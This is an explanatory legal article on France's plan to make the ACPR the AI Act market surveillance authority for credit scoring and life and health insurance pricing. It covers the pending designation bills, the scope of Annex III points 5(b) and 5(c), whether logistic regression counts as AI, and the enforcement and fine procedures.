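# The ACPR as France's planned market surveillance authority for high-risk AI in finance

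## What the ACPR is, and whether France has designated it

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) is the French supervisor of banks and insurers. The French government has chosen it to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, for two uses of AI in finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

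As of early December 2026, France had chosen the ACPR for the role but not yet appointed it, because the appointment requires a law that Parliament had not passed. In the latest news, from 3 December, the journalist Pierre Januel reported in actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* that Parliament had still not adopted the previous bill adapting French law to EU law, in which the Senate had named the ACPR, and that the government had just tabled a new one.

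### The supervisor

The ACPR dates from 2010, when France merged its separate banking and insurance supervisors after the financial crisis. In 2013 Parliament added "resolution", the orderly handling of failing banks, to its tasks and its name. The ACPR works inside the Banque de France, the central bank. The bank's governor chairs it and the bank supplies its staff, but the ACPR takes its own decisions and has its own sanctions committee.

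The ACPR supervises banks, finance companies, payment institutions, insurers, mutual insurers, and intermediaries such as brokers. A separate body, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), oversees financial markets and asset managers. The European Central Bank has led supervision of the largest French banks since 2014, through joint teams that include ACPR staff.

Prudential supervision, the older part of the ACPR's job, covers whether an institution is solvent and manages its risks soundly. Conduct supervision covers how it treats its customers. A model that scores loan applicants can matter to both, because the bank loses money if the model is wrong about who will repay, and customers suffer if it leads the bank to sell them loans they cannot afford. The AI Act would give the ACPR a third reason to examine the same model.

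### What the AI Act asks for, and of whom

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows "high-risk" systems but sets strict requirements for them, covering areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and systems that generate images or text face lighter transparency requirements, so that people know when they are dealing with a machine or its output. The Act imposes few or no requirements on most other AI systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including the two financial ones in points 5(b) and 5(c).

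A firm's duties depend on whether it is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its professional activity. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds and uses its own model is both.

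Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. The term comes from product safety law, under which these authorities check toys, machines or radio equipment on sale in the EU and can order a manufacturer to correct or withdraw a product. The AI Act extends this arrangement to software and treats a credit-scoring model as a product.

Under Article 74(6) of the Act, when a regulated financial institution places a high-risk system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, the market surveillance authority is the national authority that already supervises that institution under EU financial services law. This rule applies only if the system is directly connected with the financial service, so it covers a model that scores applicants for consumer credit but not a program that ranks applicants for a job at the bank.

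Article 74(7) allows a member state to depart from the rule and name another relevant authority, in appropriate circumstances and provided that it ensures coordination. A government might prefer a data protection authority because it deals with personal data and individual rights every day, whereas a banking supervisor has historically focused on capital. The case for the default is mostly practical, because the supervisor already knows the firms and inspects their models, and a bank would not have to explain the same model to two inspectors. France has chosen the default for points 5(b) and 5(c).

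### An EU default is not a French designation

Article 74(6) does not by itself designate the ACPR, even though EU regulations apply directly in every member state and the ACPR is clearly the authority that supervises French banks and insurers. The designation is still waiting for Parliament.

The argument only partly holds. The ACPR is the natural candidate, and France would have to justify choosing another authority. But Article 74(7) leaves France a choice, and Article 70 separately requires each state to designate its authorities and notify the European Commission of them. The Act also leaves states to set their own rules on penalties. In France, the ACPR's tasks are set by statute, in the monetary and financial code (*code monétaire et financier*), and adding to them requires another statute.

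The ACPR does not rely on Article 74(6) alone either. ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), presented at its industry meeting on AI supervision on 1 July 2026, warns on the opening slide that everything after it assumes a future designation, which "doit encore être validée par le Parlement" (Parliament must still approve it).

Most people who describe the ACPR as France's AI authority for finance are referring to a government announcement, which has even less legal force than the EU default. The AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and France missed that deadline. The announcement came on 9 September 2025, when the economy ministry's enterprise directorate (Direction générale des entreprises, DGE) published a plan for dividing the work among authorities.

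The scheme spreads market surveillance over seventeen existing authorities instead of creating a new one, so most firms would deal with a regulator they already know, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on the specialist site AI-Regulation.com. Three authorities have most of the AI use cases: the data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), with 15; the consumer protection and competition directorate (DGCCRF) with 14; and the audiovisual and digital regulator (Arcom) with 7. Most of the others have between one and three. The ACPR has the two financial uses. The DGE would coordinate strategy, and the DGCCRF would coordinate day-to-day operations.

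The plan is clear enough, though it involves many authorities. A ministry directorate cannot add new tasks to a statute, so the plan needed a bill.

### The first bill

France usually adapts its law to EU law through bills that bundle dozens of unrelated measures. These are known as DDADUE bills, after their French title, *diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*. According to the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), the one tabled in the Senate in November 2025 was the fifth such bill that Parliament had examined in five years.

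An early version of the bill contained the AI provisions, which designated the French authorities, but the government removed them before sending the bill to Parliament, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. That article dates from around January 2026 and correctly said there was no information then on when France would formalise the designations, but it was out of date within weeks. The economic affairs committee adopted the bill on 4 February 2026, and the Senate passed it at first reading on 18 February with the AI provisions back in. In the adopted text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026), the AI articles carry the label "nouveau" (new), which marks them as additions made during the Senate's reading.

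The ACPR's article is number 24 undecies. It would add a ninth item to the list of ACPR tasks in Article L. 612-1 of the monetary and financial code: "veiller au respect, par les personnes soumises à son contrôle", that is, to ensure that those under its supervision comply with certain parts of the AI Act. Those parts are:

- Chapter III, which holds the requirements for high-risk systems;
- the first three sections of Chapter IX, on monitoring after sale, serious incidents and enforcement;
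- Article 86, which gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them.

The task covers systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) that a firm within the ACPR's remit places on the market, puts into service or uses. The ACPR would also receive the powers that the AI Act provides for, and a new Article L. 612-39-2 would let its sanctions committee impose the Act's fines.

Article 24 undecies gives the ACPR the job and powers of a market surveillance authority without using that title, which follows from Article 74(6). In the next article, by contrast, the Senate expressly made the CNIL one of the competent authorities under Article 70 and referred to it as a market surveillance authority. The difference probably has no practical effect, but Article 24 undecies contains no sentence that "designates" the ACPR.

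The government had put the bill on the accelerated procedure, which lets a joint committee seek a compromise after one reading in each chamber, but it stalled in the National Assembly. The ACPR still listed it as under examination in July, and it was still not law in December. By then, the Senate's start dates of 12 May and 11 September 2026 for rules in other articles, on telecoms infrastructure and cybersecurity, had already passed.

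### The second bill

On 25 November 2026 the economy minister presented another DDADUE bill to the cabinet, as the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026) records. The official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, contains the bill, its explanatory statement, its impact study and the opinion of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on draft laws before they go to Parliament. The government chose to make that opinion public.

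The new bill has 52 articles, and actuEL Direction juridique lists the AI Act among their subjects, along with foreign investment screening and environmental criminal law. That listing does not establish that the bill designates the ACPR, or that the government has included Article 24 undecies in it, whether unchanged or amended. The Senate's February wording is therefore the firmest evidence of what a French designation would look like, and it is still a proposal.

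The difference between the bills matters to the ACPR mainly because of timing. If the new bill repeats the designation, either bill could enact it. If not, the designation still depends on the earlier bill, which has been pending in the Assembly since February. Neither route looks quick, because France elects a president in spring 2027 and Parliament normally stops sitting for some weeks beforehand.

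### The calendar, and what the missing law prevents

The delay is less serious because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them and tie the new date to the availability of technical standards, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital rules. Negotiators preferred fixed dates and reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

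| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to designate authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including points 5(b) and 5(c) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) |

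The omnibus thus delayed the obligations for points 5(b) and 5(c) by sixteen months. It did not delay the transparency duties as a whole, although it gave providers whose content-generating systems were already on the market some extra time to mark the output. A bank whose chatbot talks to customers therefore still has duties under the AI Act that the omnibus did not postpone.

The AI Act binds providers and deployers directly, so from 2 December 2027 a lender that uses a scoring model will have to meet the high-risk requirements whether or not the French Parliament has passed the missing national law. The ACPR can also examine AI under the rules it already applies. In its July presentation, it argued that financial regulation is technology-neutral, so it already has competence over any AI system that creates prudential or conduct risks, money laundering controls included. It added that in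 practice it does not yet use that competence.

Without a law, the ACPR cannot act under the AI Act itself. It could object to a scoring model as a danger to the bank's solvency, but it would have no firm legal basis for ordering the bank to withdraw the model as a non-compliant high-risk system, or for fining the bank under the Act. This has little effect for now, because the duties in question do not apply yet, but it makes preparation harder. The ACPR is working out how to supervise while Parliament could still change its remit, and firms can make a reasonable guess about who will inspect them but cannot be certain. France also remains in breach of the August 2025 deadline, so the Commission could bring infringement proceedings against it.

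In July the ACPR made its plans expressly conditional on designation. In September 2026, however, Denis Beau, of the Banque de France, said that the ACPR will take up the task in December 2027. Parliament had not completed the designation in the meantime, and Beau's date comes from the start of the EU's high-risk duties, since no French law has set one. His statement is best read as a forecast by someone well placed to make it. It will probably prove right, because the EU default, the government's scheme and the Senate's vote all point to the ACPR, but the designation still needs a vote in the National Assembly.

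## Which financial AI systems the ACPR would oversee

In July the ACPR said that the two uses it would oversee under the AI Act cover a fairly limited set of systems and are not where financial institutions use AI most today.

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers AI systems intended "for risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. A natural person is a human being rather than a company.

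Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In early December it still appeared to be a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But supervisors will probably start from the guidelines, so a bank that classifies a system differently will need good reasons.

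### Credit

A system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness or produces a credit score is high-risk. The draft defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score as any representation of creditworthiness, whether a number, a ranking or a label.

Point 5(b) does not cover systems that assess only companies. The European Commission also excludes the assessment of a business owner who backs a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders and the self-employed count as natural persons, but point 5(b) does not cover a system that scores them on business data alone.

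The draft also limits point 5(b) to "essential" services. It counts ordinary loans, mortgages, overdrafts and credit card limits as essential, but not travel loans, premium credit cards or borrowing to trade securities. This limit is open to challenge because point 5(b) itself does not contain it. The Commission takes it from the heading of point 5 and from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. In practice, the limit may not exempt many systems, because a model that scores applicants for both mortgages and travel loans is high-risk. A provider that claims its system serves only non-essential credit must also demonstrate this to the market surveillance authority.

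Several neighbouring uses are outside point 5(b):

- systems used only for pricing, such as setting the interest rate;
- systems whose primary purpose is to detect fraud;
- internal models used only for prudential purposes;
- marketing, the valuation of collateral, and help for customers filling in an application.

### Insurance

The European Commission reads "risk assessment and pricing" as covering systems that do either, not only those that do both, because a risk assessment alone can lead an insurer to refuse someone. Risk assessment includes decisions on exclusions, deductibles and coverage limits as well as on whether to offer a policy. A model that predicts yearly medical costs for a risk group and turns them into a premium is also high-risk, even though it prices a group rather than an individual.

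The Commission defines life and health insurance using the classes in Solvency II, the EU's prudential directive for insurers. Life insurance means the classes in Annex II, and health insurance means non-life classes 1 (accident) and 2 (sickness) in Annex I. Private health insurance that supplements a public system is included, which matters in France, where most people have it. Private long-term care insurance and personal pensions are also included, but motor and home insurance are not.

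Borrower insurance (*assurance emprunteur*), which repays a loan if the borrower dies, is included because it is a form of life insurance. French lenders routinely require it for a mortgage, so one home purchase can involve a system covered by point 5(b) at the bank and another covered by point 5(c) at the insurer.

Insurance-based investment products, whose value depends at least partly on markets, are excluded. They make up much of what French savers call *assurance-vie*, so the ACPR's role in life insurance is narrower than the French term suggests.

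AI systems for handling claims fall outside point 5(c) because the insurer has already accepted and priced the risk, although a wrong decision can still cost a patient money. Systems for designing products also fall outside it if they do not assess individuals.

### Intended purpose and human review

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider has to assess this before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. A system with several purposes is high-risk if any one of them is high-risk.

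Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose. If a model recommends refusing a loan and an employee makes the final decision, the model still evaluates the applicant's creditworthiness. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense if a bank could avoid the high-risk category by providing that oversight. The reviewer's role is relevant only as evidence that the system performs a minor task.

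That evidence bears on Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a system that falls within an Annex III use but does not materially influence the decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects departures from past decision patterns, and does not change a completed assessment without proper human review;
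- it performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating files.

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Scoring a borrower or assessing a life insurance applicant is profiling almost by definition. The ACPR reads the draft as confirming that activities under points 5(b) and 5(c) generally involve profiling, apart from purely preparatory tasks.

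A provider who claims the exemption must register the system in an EU database and document its assessment, explaining which condition applies and why the system does no profiling. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have abolished the registration, but the final compromise kept it in a simplified form to help market surveillance. The ACPR could ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and penalise a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

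The duty to register applies only when a system falls within an Annex III use and its provider claims the exemption. A provider that concludes its system falls outside points 5(b) and 5(c), for example because it only sets prices, does not have to register it, so the ACPR would have to find such systems by other means.

### Harder cases

Under the draft, a model that only sets a loan's interest rate is outside point 5(b), even if it uses a credit score as an input. This exclusion has a good basis in the Act's wording, since the legislator included "pricing" in point 5(c) but not in point 5(b). The result is still awkward, because a high enough rate has the same effect as a refusal. An integrated system that both assesses the borrower and sets the rate is high-risk, so a bank that wants to rely on the exclusion should check that its pricing model does not itself estimate the borrower's risk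 of default.

A system that both detects fraud and prices health insurance is high-risk, even if detecting fraud is its main function, because point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection. The fraud component avoids this classification only if it is a separate system. Point 5(b), which covers credit, does have a fraud exception, so a tool whose main purpose is to spot forged payslips is outside it even when the bank uses the tool's output to assess the applicant. The exception does not cover money-laundering checks, but these are out of scope anyway unless the system also assesses creditworthiness.

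A language model that summarises the payslips and bank statements in a loan file is probably exempt, though its provider must register it. The European Commission gives no such example for credit, but in public benefits it exempts a tool that summarises medical reports, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding. The model loses the exemption if its summary calls the applicant's finances weak, ranks the documents by usefulness or recommends a decision. These limits will be hard to enforce, because any summary leaves things out and a loan officer may not notice an omission.

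The Commission would treat several linked AI systems as a single high-risk system if their combined output materially influences a decision, even if one of them would be exempt alone. Otherwise a provider could avoid the rules by splitting a scoring model into parts. For example, one tool might extract income from documents, another might estimate living costs and a third might rank applicants. The same approach applies to AI agents that coordinate with each other. A tool is excluded only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision.

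Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, large banks can use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and calculate from those estimates how much capital they need. A recital of the AI Act indicates that systems for calculating capital should not count as high-risk, but the Commission applies this only to models that do not also assess individual borrowers. A model that also helps to approve personal loans is therefore high-risk.

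The exclusion may be narrower than it looks because of the "use test" in Article 144 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. To get permission for an IRB model, a bank must show that its ratings and default estimates play an essential role in managing risk and approving credit. The test is meant to stop banks from showing the supervisor a flattering model while using a different one for their own decisions. It also pushes them to use the capital model in lending, the use that makes a model high-risk under the AI Act.

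According to the Commission, the use test does not by itself make a capital model high-risk. A bank can run a separate scoring system that uses the IRB model's output, and then only the scoring system is high-risk. This fits poorly with the treatment of linked systems, since a default estimate that feeds a credit score can influence the decision. The draft leaves the boundary between the two systems to case-by-case assessment, so the ACPR would have to decide where it lies at each bank.

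### Whether a regression counts as AI

A system must be AI before it can be high-risk AI, and it is unclear whether logistic regression, one of the most common methods in credit scoring, qualifies. A logistic regression multiplies figures such as income, debts and missed payments by weights, adds the results into a total, z, and converts that total into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Software finds the weights by fitting the formula to past loans. A linear regression omits the conversion and predicts an amount, such as a policyholder's yearly medical costs.

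The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The ACPR counts seven criteria in the full definition and considers the definition of little practical use. A regression model arguably meets it, because its weights are derived from data rather than written by people as rules. But the finished model is a fixed formula simple enough to calculate by hand, and a recital of the Act requires inference to go beyond "basic data processing".

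In December 2024, *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that banks were seeking to exclude logistic regression from the AI Act, and that the Commission had told member states it considered such techniques to be AI. Two months later, the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system that seemed to contradict this. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. The Commission's reason is that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats a method's long use as a sign of this.

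Some banking and insurance associations read the paragraph as a clear exclusion. The ACPR calls it ambiguous, with good reason. The examples could exclude regressions themselves or only tools for speeding them up. The paragraph concerns optimisation, whereas a credit score is a prediction about a person. The models also infer, according to the paragraph, and inference is the central element of the Act's definition. The 2026 draft on high-risk systems does not resolve the ambiguity, because the European Commission refers readers back to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system".

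According to the ACPR, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) sought to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, but failed. The European Central Bank (2026) had issued an opinion on the omnibus in March, on its own initiative. According to Esposito (2026) in *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills*, the ECB's position was that linear and logistic regression in credit scoring should generally not be classed as high-risk.

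The three bodies have also asked for a change to Annex III, which the Commission can amend without a new law if certain conditions are met. The Act does not apply to regression at all if it is not AI, whereas if the Commission exempted regression from point 5(b), it would still be AI but lenders would not have to meet the high-risk requirements for it.

Leaseurope, which represents European leasing companies, argues that the Act's definition of AI should not cover logistic regression, which is deterministic and interpretable and does not change after deployment. Including it, the group says, would burden firms that use transparent methods and depart from the Act's risk-based approach. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, wants the Act to exclude such techniques explicitly, because the unchanged definition leaves firms uncertain. Supervisors also have long experience with these models.

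One argument for including regression models is that a rejected applicant loses the same loan whichever method the bank uses. Regression can also discriminate, because its weights reflect past lending and its variables can act as proxies for gender. Excluding regression would give some lenders a reason to keep using it just to avoid the Act, and a large part of credit scoring could fall outside point 5(b).

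The fact that regressions do not change after deployment is a weak reason to exclude them from the Act's definition of AI, because the definition makes adaptiveness optional and lenders can freeze more complex models too. Their interpretability is a better reason, but it supports lighter duties more than exclusion. Exempting regressions in Annex III would therefore be cleaner than straining the definition. Until the Commission or the Court of Justice clarifies the point, a lender that treats its regression model as outside the Act is taking a legal risk.

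The dispute is less urgent for models already in use. High-risk systems on the market or in service before the rules start to apply in December 2027 do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. An old scoring formula could therefore remain exempt for years, but a lender that replaces it will need to know whether the new one is AI.

### Bought scores and general-purpose models

A bank often depends on systems that other companies have built. At its July meeting the ACPR showed a diagram of its "probable" remit with three supply chains, each ending with a financial institution as deployer:

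| What the institution uses | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| A conventional AI system built for a high-risk financial use | Its provider |
| A system for a high-risk financial use, built on a general-purpose AI model | The model's provider upstream, and the system's provider downstream |
| A general-purpose AI system that can be used directly for a high-risk financial use | The provider of the general-purpose system |

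A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models, so the ACPR would oversee the systems that banks and insurers use for lending or insurance, not the underlying models.

A lender that buys only a score has a different role from one that buys the software that produces it. The European Commission gives the example of a credit agency that runs a scoring system and passes the results to lenders. The system is high-risk, and the agency is its deployer even though the lender makes the decision.

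For general-purpose systems, it matters who made the high-risk use part of the intended purpose. If a vendor presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended, and the assistant as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's advertising shows the assistant assessing borrowers.

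If a vendor has properly excluded high-risk uses of an AI assistant and a bank uses it to score loan applicants anyway, the bank takes on the provider's duties because it has changed the intended purpose. The same happens if the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. A bank could become responsible for the technical documentation and data quality of a product it did not build.

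The Senate's text covers only firms the ACPR supervises, which may not include a software company or credit agency that supplies a bank's AI system. If a fault in the system comes from the supplier's training data, the ACPR could clearly question the bank, but its authority over the supplier is less certain.

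## What market surveillance adds to financial supervision, and who does what

Financial supervision examines an institution, while market surveillance examines a product, according to *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (Beau, 2025), written when Beau was the ACPR's designated chairman. Financial rules deal with a firm's activities, operations and organisation. The AI Act deals with product safety and protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

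Suppose a bank's credit model predicts default well, so few of the borrowers it approves fail to repay. But among applicants who would have repaid, it rejects 20% of the women and 10% of the men, because it relies on characteristics such as part-time work that are more common among women.

A prudential inspector would find little wrong, since the bank's losses are low. In July the ACPR said that prudential rules do not cover fairness. Conduct rules include fairness requirements, but these are mostly meant to stop firms from selling or lending when they should not, whereas the AI Act focuses more on access. Such conduct rules rarely address cases like the one in the example, where women were refused loans they could afford.

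A market surveillance authority would examine the model itself, including the data behind it and the bank's tests for bias. The gap between 20% and 10% would not prove unlawful discrimination, because the bank might be able to justify it. Discrimination in lending was already illegal before the AI Act, but the Act adds a duty to look for it in advance and an authority that can inspect the model before a court has found discrimination.

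### What providers and deployers must show

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias and write technical documentation. It must also design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For points 5(b) and 5(c), the provider then assesses its own compliance and no outside body certifies the system, so an ACPR inspection could be the first independent check under the Act.

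A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the deployer must complete before first using the system. Most private companies that don't provide public services are exempt, but deployers of systems under points 5(b) and 5(c) must still do the assessment. It covers how and how often the bank will use the system, whom the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs. In the example, the bank should identify women as a group at risk and explain how a rejected applicant can complain.

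The bank must send the results to the market surveillance authority, so the ACPR would learn about many scoring systems without searching for them. It would not learn this way about systems that a bank wrongly treats as outside point 5(b).

The Digital Omnibus made the assessment somewhat lighter. The amending regulation, *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744 du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Journal officiel de l'Union européenne, 2026), lets a bank refer to or reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment it has done under data protection law. The Commission's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for deployers, but the list of published guidance that the ACPR showed in July did not yet include one.

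Financial institutions can meet some AI Act duties through rules they already follow. Under Article 17(4), a bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law is treated as having most of the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. The exceptions are the risk management system, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents. A bank can also keep its AI documentation and logs with its existing regulatory records, and can satisfy the deployer's duty to monitor the system by following those governance rules. The model must still meet the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

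### From a request for documents to a fine

Suppose it is 2028, France has passed the necessary law, and the ACPR has received complaints about the model in the example. The bank built the model and put it into service itself, so it is both provider and deployer. It did so after the high-risk rules began to apply. The main steps come from Articles 74 and 79 of the original Act (*Règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, Journal officiel de l'Union européenne), and the 2026 amendment did not change them.

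1. The ACPR asks the bank for information, such as its technical documentation and logs. It can also open an investigation on its own initiative and inspect the bank's premises.
2. Where it needs to, the ACPR gets full access to the documentation and to the data the bank used to train, validate and test the model. The bank may have to provide this access remotely.
3. The ACPR can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and if checks based on the data and documentation are exhausted or have proved insufficient. It may seldom need the code for a credit model, since test results would usually reveal unequal rejection rates.
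4. If the ACPR has sufficient reason to think the model endangers fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the model complies with the Act. It must inform the authorities that protect those rights and cooperate with them.
5. If the model does not comply, the ACPR orders the bank to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. That is very little time to retrain and validate a credit model, so the bank might have to go back to an older model or to manual decisions.
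6. If the bank does not act, the ACPR can provisionally prohibit or restrict the model. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

In the Act, "withdrawal" means only preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For a model that a bank built for itself, the relevant measure is a recall, which includes disabling a system already in use.

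Under Article 82, the authority can require further measures even when a high-risk system meets the requirements, if the system still endangers fundamental rights.

A fine is a separate decision. Article 99 sets three ceilings, and for large firms the higher of the two figures applies:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
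| Breaching the main duties of providers or deployers, or the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

For a bank with a turnover of €40 billion, the 3% ceiling is €1.2 billion. The authority has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected, so an actual fine could be far lower. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. The omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies, for the second and third rows of the table.

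The list of duties subject to the 3% ceiling on fines includes Article 26, on the general duties of deployers, but not Article 27, on the fundamental rights impact assessment. A bank that skips the assessment therefore does not clearly face that ceiling, and France would have to set the penalty itself. The omnibus added other duties to the list, but not Article 27.

One addition concerns a bank that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider. The original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing, or risk a fine. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not make its system high-risk. A bank that ignores this restriction could have to give the ACPR documentation that the original provider is free to withhold.

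Under the Sénat text, the ACPR's sanctions committee would impose the fines. The committee is separate from the college that supervises firms and opens disciplinary cases, so the people who decided to pursue the bank would not set the penalty.

### The ACPR's two sources of competence

The ACPR says its competence over AI comes from two complementary sources: the AI Act, for points 5(b) and 5(c), and technology-neutral financial law, for any AI system that creates prudential or conduct risks. For example, EU digital resilience rules already apply to a cyberattack on an AI system, and bank capital rules treat information technology failures as an operational risk.

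Financial law covers much more than the two high-risk uses. Beau lists areas where AI could create significant risks but the high-risk rules do not apply: business lending, fraud prevention, money-laundering controls, automated trading, and motor and home insurance.

The ACPR admits that it does not yet use this wider competence, which matters because firms use AI most outside points 5(b) and 5(c). Beau writes that AI algorithms in finance are "currently not subject to very comprehensive oversight". Designating the ACPR under the AI Act would not by itself widen that oversight, and could narrow it if a small team spent its time on the two listed uses.

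The ACPR plans to design one framework for supervising AI under both sets of rules. It argues mainly that their requirements are very similar, even though their stated aims and presentation differ. Beau adds that supervision should be proportionate to risk and use the ACPR's ordinary inspections as much as possible. He believes this is also why the EU legislator gave the job to financial supervisors, and that it avoids complicating rules that should be made simpler.

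The evidence that the AI Act and financial-sector rules are similar comes from comparisons by European supervisors. When Beau wrote, the European Banking Authority (EBA) and its insurance counterpart, EIOPA, had not finished this work. The EBA reported on banking and payments in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions between the AI Act and the sector's rules, saw no immediate need for new guidelines, and expected firms to need some effort to combine the two. In insurance, according to Beau, an EIOPA opinion showed almost equivalent obligations with two minor differences: the administrative duties differ, and insurance rules adjust their demands to the risk of each system.

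The case for a common framework is therefore good for governance, documentation and security. A bank could describe a model once and use the same file for both financial supervision and market surveillance. The case is weaker for fairness, which the ACPR itself says prudential rules do not cover. The ACPR's powers also differ between models. It could examine a motor insurance model with the same methods it uses for a life insurance model, but it could not order a recall of the motor insurance model under the high-risk rules, and any objection to unfair pricing would need a basis in insurance or anti-discrimination law.

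### The CNIL and the two court rulings

The CNIL can examine the same credit model because the model uses personal data. Its powers come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so they do not depend on the AI Act or on the missing French law. The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened the CNIL's position in two cases about credit scores.

In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, a lender had refused an applicant after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked the agency to explain the score and delete incorrect data. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only in limited cases and with safeguards, such as the right to have a person intervene. If calculating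 the score did not count as a decision, a lender and an agency could avoid these rules by dividing the work between them.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the outcome may be. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much to disclose.

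In one of its two roles under the AI Act, the CNIL is among the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77. At the ACPR's July meeting, it described this role as limited to data protection. Under the amended article, a rights authority requests the documents it needs from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the firm if necessary. The two authorities must cooperate closely. The CNIL keeps its own powers and can still question the bank directly under the GDPR.

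The CNIL would also be the market surveillance authority for uses such as recruitment, biometrics and most law enforcement. Under the government's plan, the ACPR would cover financial services that financial institutions provide, and the CNIL appears to have the rest of the category that includes credit scoring. The CNIL might therefore be responsible for an independent credit agency outside the ACPR's remit, even when a bank supervised by the ACPR relies on the agency's scores.

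### The AMF, the DGCCRF and the European bodies

The government's plan gives the AMF no formal role under the AI Act. Annex III lists no high-risk use in trading, asset management or investment advice. The AMF can still apply financial markets law to a firm whose trading algorithm breaks the rules. Since 2010, the AMF and the ACPR have had a joint unit that coordinates their oversight of how firms market financial products. The unit is not an AI Act body, but it could be a convenient place to discuss AI that recommends investments.

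The DGCCRF would coordinate the French authorities and represent them in the European group where market surveillance authorities cooperate. It would not supervise the ACPR or review its decisions. It also enforces some rules that affect banks directly, including the transparency duties for chatbots, whose enforcement it shares with Arcom.

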